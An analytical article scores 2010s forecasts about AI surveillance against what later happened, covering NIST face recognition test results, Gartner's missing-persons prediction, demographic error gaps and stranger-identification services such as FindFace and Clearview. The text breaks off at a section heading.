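# How 2010s forecasts about AI surveillance and inference turned out

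## What did people forecast in the 2010s, and how can a forecast be scored?

During the 2010s artificial intelligence became much better at finding patterns in photographs, recordings and the traces people leave online. Many people predicted that it would soon reveal who a stranger is, how they feel, how they vote, and whether they are lying or about to commit a crime. These predictions mattered because police forces and employers had to decide what to buy, legislators what to restrict, and ordinary people what to keep off the internet.

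Vendors, market analysts, academics, governments and civil liberties groups all made forecasts. Vendors made some of the boldest. In 2016 the Israeli start-up Faception told reporters that its software could spot terrorists by their faces. Market analysts forecast the size of the trade and its effects, and Gartner (2018), a research firm, predicted that face recognition would cut the number of missing people by 80%. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, said in 2017 that software would come to read political views and intelligence from faces. Governments published plans with deadlines, such as the Chinese State Council's 2014 outline for a "social credit system" to rate trustworthiness by 2020. Civil liberties groups issued warnings. In 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union warned that software would turn cameras that only record into cameras that watch and judge. Vendors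 and campaigners wanted opposite things, but both often assumed that the technology would work.

### Recognising a person and inferring something about them

Recognition means working out who someone is. In verification, software checks whether two samples, such as a passport photo and a face at the border, come from the same person (a one-to-one comparison). In identification, it searches a database for the person in a sample (one-to-many). Live face recognition is a form of identification in which cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist in real time. All these tasks have ground truth, an independent record of the right answer against which a tester can check the output. For example, a tester who took both photographs in a verification test knows whether they show the same person.

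Inferences about what someone feels, is or will do are harder to check, because ground truth is often missing. Suppose software labels a job applicant as anxious. A tester can ask the applicant or onlookers, but their answers may differ, and neither is a direct measurement of the feeling. Crime prediction has a similar problem. There is no complete list of crimes committed, only those the police recorded, which depend partly on where they patrolled.

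Some traits, such as how someone voted, are easier to check because people know the answer and can report it. Even then, a good test result can mislead because of confounding, where a classifier relies on something that merely correlates with the trait, such as grooming or photo style. For example, a program that guesses politics from beards and sunglasses is not inferring it from the face itself.

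### What makes a forecast scorable

Forecasts also differ in whether they concern capability (what a system will be able to do), deployment (how widely people will use it) or consequences (what its use will bring about). For face matching at airports, "software will match passport photos as well as a border guard" is about capability, "half of all airports will use it" is about deployment, and "queues will halve" is about consequences. Consequences depend on both capability and deployment. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to the software working, 70% to airports buying it if it works, and 70% to queues halving if they buy it should give the queues only a 34% chance of halving (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Consequence forecasts are therefore the easiest to get wrong, even for people who understand the technology.

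A forecast overshoots when it predicts more change, or earlier change, than happened, and undershoots when it predicts less or later. Scoring a forecast this way requires a date and a measurable threshold. Kosinski's prediction about politics and intelligence had no deadline, so it could never be judged to have failed. Gartner's 2018 list predicted that by 2023 privacy rules would end up "crippling the current internet ad revenue machine", but gave no level of lost revenue that would count as crippling. It also predicted that 80% of AI projects would remain "alchemy" through 2020. That forecast has a date and a percentage, but it can't be scored because there is no way to measure which projects count as alchemy.

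Scoring works best in a fixed order. The scorer first copies out the forecast's exact wording and publication date, decides whether the forecast concerns capability, deployment or consequences, and chooses a measure and a threshold from the wording alone. The scorer looks up what happened only after these steps. The scorer then compares the result with a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "the old trend will continue", because a forecast that does worse than the baseline added nothing. If the forecaster also named a cause, the scorer checks whether that cause produced the outcome. Finally, the scorer records whether the forecast came true, overshot, undershot or was too vague to judge.

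### Error rates, base rates and precision

Capability forecasts in this field usually claim a level of accuracy, but accuracy figures can mislead. An invented example shows why. Cameras in a railway station scan 100,000 people in a day, and 100 of them are on a police watchlist. The base rate, meaning the share of people examined who have the trait being sought, is therefore 0.1%.

The miss rate is the share of searches that fail to find a person who is in the database. Here each passing face is one search and the watchlist is the database. If 100 of 100,000 travellers are on the watchlist, a 10% miss rate means the system flags 90 of them and misses 10. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, the system wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900 travellers.

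Officers thus receive 1,089 alerts, of which 90 are right. Precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, is 90 ÷ 1,089, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve people the officers stop are the wrong people. Yet the system classified 98,991 of the 100,000 travellers correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. (A camera with its plug pulled out would flag nobody and score 99.9%.)

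Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With the same software and the same crowd, precision rises to about 48% if 1,000 people are wanted and drops below 1% if only 10 are. A trial in which half the faces belong to wanted people will therefore make a system look far more useful than it will be in a station.

Most such systems produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the system raises an alert. A stricter cut-off means fewer false alarms and more misses. To compare classifiers without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC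 is 0.75. The calculation ignores how rare positive cases are, so a classifier with a high AUC can still have very low precision. Newspapers often misreported AUC figures as "percent accurate".

### Scoring stated probabilities

Some forecasters attach probabilities to their claims, which allows finer scoring. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or does not.

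Calibration alone is a weak test. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can say "30% chance of rain" every morning, be perfectly calibrated, and help nobody decide about an umbrella. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

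Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, scores (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An 80% forecast adds 0.64 to the sum if the event doesn't happen, sixteen times the 0.04 it adds if the event does.

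The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. But hardly any of the public claims about AI surveillance came with a probability, so anyone scoring them this way must first guess how sure the forecaster was.

### A worked example: face recognition and missing people

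Gartner's forecast about missing people is a consequence forecast, and it is better specified than most because it gives a date, a size, a baseline year and a cause. In a press release of 16 October 2018, the firm predicted that AI face recognition would reduce the number of missing people "in mature markets" by 80% between 2018 and 2023. Its analysts expected families and institutions to opt in to facial matching and 3D face images for vulnerable people, such as children and the elderly. They also expected better image libraries, growing public acceptance and cameras that filter images on the device to contribute. They did not expect cameras to find many missing people in crowds.

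The obvious American measure is the number of missing-person entries that police make each year in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database run by the FBI. For 2018 the total was 612,846, according to Fox 13's *More than 600,000 of Americans go missing every year; most are ‘runaways’* (2019). For 2023, the Black and Missing Foundation's *Missing Persons Statistics 2023* reproduces the FBI's breakdown by sex: 280,031 female, 283,185 male and 173 unknown, which makes 563,389. The change is

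(612,846 − 563,389) ÷ 612,846 = 8.1%

An 80% reduction would have left about 122,600 entries. The real fall was about a tenth of the forecast one.

Cameras seem to explain little of even that 8% decline. Nearly all of it was among children, whose entries numbered 424,066 in 2018 and 421,394 in 2019, according to *Key Facts*, a page from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. The count fell to 365,348 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and that one-year drop is larger than the whole decline in children's entries between 2018 and 2023. Schools closed and teenagers stayed at home that year, which seems a likelier explanation than face recognition. By 2023 the number had risen again to 375,304. All other entries, mostly for adults, barely changed, from 188,780 in 2018 to 188,085 in 2023 (both calculated by subtraction).

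The 2023 figure for children was 16,210 higher than the 2022 figure of 359,094, which First Coast News reported in *More than 40% of child abductions take place over the summer*. The U.S. Marshals Service's *USMS Recognizes National Missing Children's Day* describes the change as a decrease of 16,210, so anyone who scored a forecast from that press release would have had the direction wrong.

Entries were already falling long before Gartner made its forecast. The FBI's *NCIC Missing Person File Report for 2008* lists 778,161 of them. The total fell by about 2.4% a year from 2008 to 2018 and by about 1.7% a year from 2018 to 2023. Extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast fall of about 11%, which would have missed by three percentage points. A forecast of no change would have missed by eight points, and Gartner's missed by 72.

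The forecast could hardly have come true on this measure, even though face recognition became far more accurate in these years. Each entry records that somebody went missing, and it stays in the year's total even if that person is found an hour later, by camera or otherwise. Only preventing disappearances could have cut the total by 80%. Most of these cases also don't involve searching for an unknown face in a crowd. Police classify just under half of all reports by type, and Fox 13 found that 95.4% of those concern runaways. NCMEC's own 2019 caseload was 91% endangered runaways. Many missing people also come back quickly without any technology. In the UK, 81% of missing children and 77% of missing adults turn up within 24 hours, according to the *Key information* page of the British charity Missing People.

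Gartner's "missing people" can fairly be read as those still missing on a given day, a number that finding people faster would reduce. Fox 13 put that number at 85,459 for the last day of 2018. Even on this reading, face recognition would have to resolve tens of thousands of cases, far more than its sellers report. Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces, announced in *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (October 2026) that an operation with a child protection task force had located 34 children and teenagers. American police made more than 375,000 entries for missing children in 2023 alone.

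Figures from one country can refute a claim about "mature markets" more easily than they can confirm it. If Gartner meant that missing-person cases would fall by 80% in each rich country, the 8% fall in the United States is enough to refute the forecast. If it meant the combined total, the answer depends on the US share of cases. If the United States had more than about 22% of all cases in mature markets in 2018, the total could not have fallen by 80%, even if nobody had gone missing anywhere else in 2023. The United States has roughly a quarter of the rich world's population, so its share was probably above 22%, though nobody can verify this because countries count cases differently.

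British police, for instance, count calls, incidents and individuals separately. England and Wales recorded 382,960 calls about missing people in the year to March 2019, according to the National Crime Agency's *Statistical Tables for UK Missing Persons Data Report, 2019/2020*. *Disproportion and Decision*, a study of police risk assessment, gives 378,272 for 2023/24, about 1% fewer.

The American figures also have gaps. *2023 Missing American Indian and Alaska Native Persons*, from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), says that entries count incidents rather than people, so someone who runs away three times in a year can appear three times. It also says that police must enter missing people under 21 but don't have to enter older adults. These gaps would matter if the forecast had been close. But recording practice would have had to change drastically in five years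 to turn an 8% fall into an 80% one, and there is no sign that it did.

Gartner's forecast was far too high. Gartner gave no probability, so the forecast's Brier score depends on how "there will be" is read. If it means certainty, the score is 1, the worst possible. If it means 70%, the score is 0.49, about twice the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

### What a review like this can miss

The Gartner forecast is easy to score partly because it was written down with a number, which is also why people remember it. Journalists report predictions that software will find missing people or unmask terrorists, but seldom an engineer's view that error rates will fall a little next year. Any collection of forecasts drawn from the news will therefore include too many dramatic ones, and will look less accurate than the typical expert's private opinion was. Reviews of other technology forecasts have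 the same problem.

Vague wording distorts scores in a different way. A scorer can judge almost any vague forecast right or wrong, depending on how generous they are. Forecasts too vague to score are left out of the count, so careless forecasters escape blame while those who gave a figure are blamed for their errors. Gartner deserves some credit for making a forecast that could turn out to be false.

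Hindsight also influences the choice of measure, because a scorer in 2026 already knows how things went. For missing people, the choice happens not to matter. American entries fell by 8% overall, children's entries by 11.5%, and calls in England and Wales by 1%, all far short of the forecast 80%. Had the forecast been a 10% reduction, these measures would have given three different verdicts. The best protection is to report the rival measures alongside the chosen one, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the choice.

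## Did face recognition become as accurate as forecast?

Face recognition itself did much better than Gartner's forecast about missing people. By 2018 it was far more accurate on good portrait photographs than anyone had reason to expect from its record up to 2014. It also improved on poor photographs but remained much worse on them, so the portrait results overstate its general accuracy.

Most of the evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers send NIST their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen. Patrick Grother, the computer scientist in charge of the tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that hiding the photographs "reduces the opportunities to cheat".

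### How software compares two faces

Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph and turns it into a list of numbers called a template. *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) sets out the standard procedure for comparing templates. Each pair gets a similarity score, which is higher when the faces are more alike. In a search, the software scores the new photograph against everyone in the database and sorts the results, with the most likely person at rank 1. If the operator sets a threshold, the software reports only candidates who score above it.

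Suppose a template has only three numbers. Two photographs of the same woman give (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a photograph of a stranger gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). A common way to score a pair of photographs is to multiply their lists position by position and add the results. The woman's two photographs score 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Her first photograph and the stranger's score 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. With a threshold of 0.7, the software matches the woman's two photographs and rejects the stranger's.

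Real templates are longer but still small. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that the most accurate program stored a face in 1,024 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of plain text.

Until the mid-2010s, engineers mostly chose by hand what the numbers in a template would measure, such as how brightness changes around the eyes and mouth. Those measurements shift when a person turns their head or the light changes, so the same face could produce quite different templates. A convolutional neural network instead learns what to measure from examples. It passes the image through many layers of small filters, each responding to a pattern such as an edge or, in later layers, a larger part of the face. Developers train it on photographs of people whose identities they know. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the filters so that pictures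 of the same person get more similar templates than pictures of different people. If the training pictures show people laughing, in shadow or looking sideways, the network learns to ignore those differences.

Computer scientists had built convolutional networks since the 1980s. According to *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* (Grother, Ngan and colleagues, 2017), the new developments were fast processors, free software and huge collections of labelled faces from the web. The first researchers to apply these networks to faces trained them on images of roughly ten thousand people, and later researchers used images of roughly ten million.

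### What NIST measured

NIST (2018) reported that 0.2% of searches failed that year, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. A search failed if the database held another photograph of the person but the software didn't rank it first. NIST tested 127 programs from 39 developers in 2018, using 26.6 million photographs.

The three figures come from different tests. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011) found in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* that the best program missed 8% of people in a database of 1.6 million police mugshots and 5% in one of 1.8 million visa applicants. The "5%" therefore looks like the visa result. For the 2014 figure, NIST took programs that developers submitted in October 2013 and ran them on pictures of 1.6 million people. The pictures were 86% mugshots and 14% webcam images.

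The evidence for the jump after 2013 is stronger, because NIST also ran the 2018 programs on the 2013 photographs. The best program missed 4.1% of people in 2013, and the best in 2018 missed 0.23%. The improvement was widespread, with at least 28 developers beating the 2013 winner by 2018. For the years before 2013, NIST's 2014 press release *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve* reports that the four groups that entered both rounds of testing cut their errors by between 10% and almost 30% in three years.

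All these figures describe searches with no threshold, in which the software always puts somebody at the top of the list, even when the person it is looking for isn't in the database. That suits a detective who has time to check fifty candidates, but not an airport, where few of the people scanned are in the database and an officer has to check every alarm. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the database raised a false alarm, the best miss rate fell from 9.7% in 2013 to 1.6% in 2018. That is a sixfold improvement, compared with twentyfold without a threshold. On a newer and harder set of 12 million people, the best program missed 10.7% at the same false alarm rate.

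### What a forecaster in 2014 would have predicted

A forecaster who knew only the first two headline error rates, 5% and 4%, would have expected another one-fifth drop, to 3.2%, by 2018. The actual rate was 0.2%. Even applying the best improvement among the four returning groups, 30% in three years, to the 2013 miss rate of 4.1% would have given 2.3%, still far too high.

The longer record pointed to faster progress. Jackson (2007), in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*, reported that the only program in the first American government test in 1993 wrongly rejected 79% of pairs of photographs of the same person, at a false-match rate of one in 1,000. By 2010 the best program rejected 0.3% at the same false-match rate. That is about eight halvings in 17 years, which suggests that errors halve roughly every two years. The rule is rough because the photographs changed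 over that period and the tests were of verification. Progress was faster in the last eight years of the period. On one set of visa photographs that NIST used three times, the error rate fell from 20% in 2002 to 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010, or nearly tenfold every four years.

Applied to searches, these rules give quite different forecasts for 2018:

| Rule | Starting point | Forecast for 2018 | Forecast ÷ actual (0.2%) |
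|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the 2010–2014 trend | 4% in 2014 | 3.2% | 16 |
| Continue the best group's trend | 4.1% in 2013 | 2.3% | 11 |
| Halve every two years | 4% in 2014 | 1% | 5 |
| Halve every two years | 5% in 2010 | 0.31% | 1.6 |
| Cut tenfold every four years | 4% in 2014 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Cut tenfold every four years | 5% in 2010 | 0.05% | 0.25 |

Every forecast that starts in 2013 or 2014 underestimates how accurate face recognition became. The forecasts that rely on the most recent data do worst, although a cautious analyst would probably have thought them the most responsible. Only the rule that assumes the fastest improvement, applied from 2010, overestimates it.

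The halving rule looks good when applied from 2010, but it would have been hard to stick with. It implies 1.25% for 2014, when the actual figure was 4%, about three times as high. A forecaster who had published the rule might well have abandoned it in the middle of the decade, just before it became accurate.

Progress came in bursts. Errors fell slowly between 1993 and 1997, from 79% to 54%. By 2013 developers were getting little more out of hand-designed features, and within a few years most of them had switched to neural networks. The new approach came from outside face recognition. In 2012 a convolutional network had won ImageNet, the main contest for labelling everyday photographs, by a wide margin. Forecasters could not have predicted the jump from face recognition's past error rates alone, but looking at which new methods were already working on similar problems would have given them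 a reason to expect one, though probably not to predict its size.

### Targets and predictions that people published

Explicit accuracy targets were rare, though China's police ministry set one for a national face search system. The clearest American target predates the 2010s. Jonathon Phillips, who managed NIST's tests at the time, told MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software* (2007) that the government's Face Recognition Grand Challenge had aimed for a tenfold improvement on the 2002 results. Phillips (2009) reported that the 2006 tests had met this target for people facing the camera in controlled light, conditions that are rare outside passport offices.

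In 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies, offered $50,000 in prizes for face recognition. The prizes rewarded the fastest and most accurate programs, however many errors they made, so the contest set no target that later results could be checked against.

In April 2018, Grother and Brian Martin, a research director at the French vendor IDEMIA, both said that face recognition was improving at least as fast as Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They were describing the recent past and were right about it. Read as a forecast that errors will keep halving every two years, their remark implies a miss rate of about 0.0125%, or one search in 8,000, by late 2026.

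NIST's portraits can hardly test whether face recognition became as accurate as forecast, because errors in the test data limit what they can measure. In 2018 the best program failed to include the right person among its top 50 candidates in only 0.06% of searches, which Grother and colleagues put close to the rate of clerical mistakes in the records. NIST (2021) later removed unusable images, such as tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the intended person, and every program's miss rate fell as a result.

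### Portraits and poor photographs

Picture quality affects accuracy much more than a year's improvement in software does. The 2017 prize contest included a verification test on 141,331 news photographs of 3,548 adults. These people were not posing for identity photographs, and some had turned away or had a hand in front of their face. The winning program, from NTechLab, failed to match 22% of genuine pairs at a false-match rate of one in 1,000. The best program in 2010, which did not use a neural network, had failed on 0.3% of visa photographs at the same rate.

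In the 2013 round of tests, searches using webcam pictures failed about three times as often as searches using better ones. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed the low headline error rates to the use of mugshots, most of them taken with a cooperative subject and an attendant present, and warned that accuracy would decline under other conditions.

Face recognition also becomes less accurate as photographs age. In 2018, NIST enrolled 3.1 million people and searched for them with later photographs. The best program missed 0.32% when the photographs were taken two years apart and 1.6% when they were taken 18 years apart. A weaker program, from Rank One, missed 2.1% and 15.4%. This kind of progress won't reduce some errors, since every program that NIST tried on identical twins matched one twin to the other in at least 99% of searches.

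Miss rates in the same test also varied widely by developer, from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%. A forecast that "face recognition will be 99% accurate by 2018" would have been right about the best programs but badly wrong about some of the others on sale.

### How accurate it is in 2026

Face recognition on portraits has little room left to improve. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported incremental improvements from the newest programs in NIST's February 2023 update, which were smaller than the leap before 2018. Accuracy with a strict threshold, the harder task, has also improved. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, reported that IDEMIA had a miss rate of 0.16% on 1.6 million mugshots, with a threshold that allowed three false alarms in 1,000 searches. The 2018 figure of 1.6% had a stricter limit of one in 1,000,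 so part of the tenfold improvement comes from the easier setting.

Face recognition on border photographs is still improving quickly. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the division that sells to governments, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's visa-border search test, with over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. If the two entries were a year apart, errors at that pace would halve about every 16 months, slightly faster than Moore's Law. However, vendors choose which results to announce, and one year of improvement does not establish a trend. Comparisons with older results are also less certain because NIST paused testing until September 2025 to introduce new sets of images, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

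Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* reported that the American vendor ROC had a miss rate "just below 0.001 percent", or one in 100,000, in searches of 1.6 million people. This is almost certainly a unit error that makes the miss rate look 100 times lower than it was. NIST prints miss rates as fractions, so 0.001 means 0.1%, or one in 1,000. ID Tech Wire converted the same notation correctly when it reported a visa-border miss rate of 0.0035 as 99.65% accuracy. A rate of 0.001% would also be far below the 0.06% that NIST's record-keeping mistakes could account for in 2018, though that figure came from a different set of photographs.

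Even 0.1% would be an excellent result if it held for all the pictures in that test. The searches used pictures from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks, and ROC (2025) described the kiosk pictures as lower in quality or taken off-angle. The trade report gave a single figure for both. ROC also came second among Western vendors on faces in full profile. Commercial products could not match profiles at all in 2010, so this was much more than a gradual improvement.

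### Who the errors fall on

In NIST's 2010 tests on mugshots, programs recognised men more easily than women and Asian people more easily than white people. Grother, Quinn and Phillips warned that these differences might be due to confounding. For instance, women are shorter on average, so a camera at a fixed height photographs them from a worse angle.

The warning that drew most attention was *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how well three companies' programs identified gender in photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. A program that mistakes a woman for a man can still match two photographs of her, so the 34.7% is not an error rate for face recognition.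 The result did give good reason to suspect that developers had trained their software on too few dark-skinned women.

NIST tested recognition itself the following year, in 189 programs from 99 developers. Grother, quoted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), said that most of them showed differences between demographic groups. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, explained that NIST set each program's threshold to give a fixed result for white men, such as one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and then measured other groups at the same threshold. The resulting ratio between groups doesn't depend on how strict each vendor's default setting is.

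People drew opposite conclusions from the same data. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, looked at the 17 most accurate verification programs. It pointed out that more than half had false-match rates of 0.03% or less for black men, Asian men and white women when the rate for white men was 0.01%. That is few errors, at most three in 10,000 comparisons, but it can be three times the rate for white men. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* covered a wider range of programs. It found that false-match rates were often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, although the gap was often under one percentage point.

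How much a false match rate matters depends on how many faces the software compares. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, so neither 0.01% nor 0.03% is worth worrying about. A search through 10,000 strangers at those rates produces about one false match for a white man and up to three for someone in another group. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a man who spent 17 months in jail after a false match.

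Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) reported Grother's statement that demographic differences were smaller than four years earlier, and added that they should keep shrinking as overall accuracy improved. This forecast gave no date or amount, so we can check only whether the differences shrank, and the answer differs for the two kinds of error.

The forecast came true for misses, at least on good photographs. In 2024 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the remaining differences between demographic groups as "extremely small" for the best programs when both pictures are of high quality, though they can be significant when the pictures are poor. The forecast was only partly right for false matches. NIST reported in 2019 that a few search programs had "undetectable" differences in false positives. But in 2024 the National Academies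 still found higher false-match rates for some groups in the best verification programs that Western companies had trained mostly on white faces, although the rates were low in absolute terms.

The way templates work suggests why false matches proved harder to fix. Two good pictures of one person now score so far above the threshold that slightly worse templates for some groups rarely cause a miss. False matches depend on how far apart the software places strangers' templates. If developers train it on few faces from some group, it learns less about what distinguishes those people and places their templates closer together. In the invented example, strangers scored 0.36 against a threshold of 0.7. If strangers within a poorly represented group typically score 0.55, many more of those pairs will cross 0.7 by chance. Improving the software's overall accuracy doesn't remove that difference unless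 developers also train it on more varied faces.

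## Can a stranger now be identified from a photograph, as forecast?

Even accurate face recognition software can name a stranger only if its database holds a named photograph of that person. Around 2010, a few people noticed that Facebook's users were building such a database in public, and they forecast that a camera would soon be enough to identify someone. This has largely come true for people with photographs online. The forecasters were less accurate about who would offer the service.

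### The forecasts of 2010 and 2011

Search Engine Land's *Google CEO Schmidt Fuels Critics With Controversial Privacy Remarks* quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, telling a conference in August 2010: "Show us 14 photos of yourself and we can identify who you are." Accounts differ on the system's reliability. CNET's *Google's Schmidt* reported "a good chance" of identification, while an attendee's live notes, in steve.blog's *Techonomy Kickoff Lunch* (2010), put it at 95%. In 2011 Schmidt told a Minnesota audience that Google's system had a 50% chance of naming someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online, according to the Star Tribune. The 50% figure is the most believable because it comes with conditions and is the least flattering to Google.

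Schmidt also forecast in May 2011 that the technology would soon let someone build a database of everyone's faces, as Marketplace's *"Too creepy for Google" barrier somehow met* (2011) reported. He said Google was unlikely to do it but some other company would, according to Spak's *Google* (2011).

In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014), Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman described three experiments they had first presented in 2011. They used PittPatt, a commercial face recognition program whose maker Google later bought.

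The first experiment tried to name members of a dating site who used pseudonyms. The researchers downloaded the main profile photographs of Facebook users who seemed to live in one North American city, and PittPatt found 110,984 faces in them. It compared these with 4,959 dating profiles from the same city, more than 500 million pairs, in about 15 hours. The researchers took the best match for each profile and asked at least five people whether the two pictures showed the same person. A majority said yes for 610 profiles, about one in ten of the 5,818 in the sample and 12% of those in which PittPatt had found a face. The software's best match was therefore usually the wrong person. The 610 matches are also uncertain, because the researchers could not check them against the members' real identities and the judges may have accepted lookalikes.

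In the second and best-known experiment, 93 passers-by on a college campus agreed to have a webcam take three pictures of them. While they filled in a survey, PittPatt searched 353,234 faces from the college's Facebook network. Three judges looked at the ten best matches for each person and agreed unanimously on a match for 29 people, or 31%. Each search took about three seconds of computing time. One participant had said that his privacy settings would make him impossible to find, but the software found him in a photograph on a friend's profile.

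In the third experiment, the researchers used the Facebook profiles they had found to guess personal details. Eighteen of the 29 people answered a follow-up survey. For three of the 18, the researchers got within two guesses the first five digits of their Social Security number, which Americans use for tax and credit. Random guessing would succeed 0.0028% of the time.

Acquisti and colleagues thought it plausible that the largest internet companies would start selling identification to governments and businesses, including small shops. They also thought that searching for a face might become as ordinary as searching for a name, and that cameras in glasses would make it possible to identify people without their cooperation. They gave no dates and mostly hedged their forecasts with "may".

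### Why a face search needs a huge database and very few errors

If a share c of strangers have a named photograph in the database, and the software misses a share m of those, it can name c × (1 − m) of all strangers. The researchers estimated that c was at most about 89% on the campus, because some participants did not belong to the college's Facebook network. On a city street it would have been far lower. Collecting more photographs raises c, but it also raises the chance that the software will mistake a person for someone who looks similar.

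If one stranger's photograph in a million scores as a better match than the person's own, the right person comes top about 70% of the time among 353,234 faces. Among a billion photographs, about a thousand strangers rank above them, so the search is useless.

Neural networks made face recognition accurate enough to search billions of photographs. The strict setting in NIST's 2018 tests allowed one false alarm per 1,000 searches of 12 million people, or roughly one false match in 12 billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 50 billion photographs would return about four false matches, few enough for a person to check by eye. The best program still missed about a tenth of people at that setting, and snapshots are harder to match than portraits, though a scraped database partly makes up for this by holding several pictures of the same person.

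### From Google Goggles to Clearview

Google had already left face recognition out of Goggles, its visual search app, after campaigners warned that it would help stalkers, according to Fierce Network's *Google privacy storm may stall face recognition plans*. In 2013, under pressure from Congress, it also banned face recognition apps on Google Glass, its camera glasses, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google Irks Developers with Ruling on Facial-Recognition Apps* (2013).

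A small American company tried anyway. FacialNetwork (2014) demonstrated NameTag, an app for Glass that compared a face with millions of public images, and said it was preparing for many users. Senator Al Franken had asked the company in February 2014 to delay the launch, according to The Hill's *Sen. Franken has ‘deep concern’ about Google Glass app NameTag*. In September Facebook's lawyers sent the company a cease-and-desist letter.

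FindFace, a Russian service that opened in early 2016, was the first to reach a mass audience. It searched profile pictures on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and had 500,000 users within two months, according to The Independent's *FindFace app which uses facial recognition to identify strangers on social media*. NTechLab, the company behind it and later a winner of the American prize contest of 2017, put FindFace's reliability at 70% over a database of nearly a billion photographs, according to Identity Week's *Controversy grows over Russian face recognition app*.

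Outside tests broadly supported that figure for good pictures. The security company Kaspersky tried FindFace on its own staff and found nine out of ten from posed photographs, but accuracy fell by half or two-thirds with pictures taken covertly in the street or the metro. An art student who photographed metro passengers found 60 to 70% of those aged 18 to 35, according to Biometric Update's *Russian photographer uses facial recognition in social media experiment*. Young people use social networks more, so this result is weak evidence about older passengers.

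People used FindFace against others almost immediately. Meduza's *FindFace, Lose Hope* (2016) reported that some users had identified women who appeared in pornography, and had harassed the women's friends and families. That May, Fortune (2016) wrote that Western countries had not reached this point "yet".

NTechLab closed FindFace to the public in the autumn of 2018 to focus on business and government customers. A replacement called SearchFace, later known as FindClone, appeared within months. Meduza's *Creeped out by Facebook's algorithms* (2019) described a man who tested it with a photo of his contorted face and got back wedding pictures he had never seen, which someone had posted to a locked account.

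By 2022, a monthly subscription cost $5 for FindClone and $29.99 for PimEyes, which searches ordinary websites rather than social media. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* found people using such sites to expose sex workers and to identify Russian soldiers suspected of war crimes. It also found mistakes by experienced users, including a Dutch journalist who relied on a PimEyes result and publicly misidentified a woman in a video from besieged Mariupol.

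Clearview AI, which launched its app in 2017, operated on a larger scale. By January 2020 it was advertising more than three billion images scraped from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, and American police were using it on cases from shoplifting to murder, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Hot Air's *The secretive company that might end privacy as we know it* (2020). By 2024 the company was claiming more than 50 billion images.

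### Agents' phones and camera glasses

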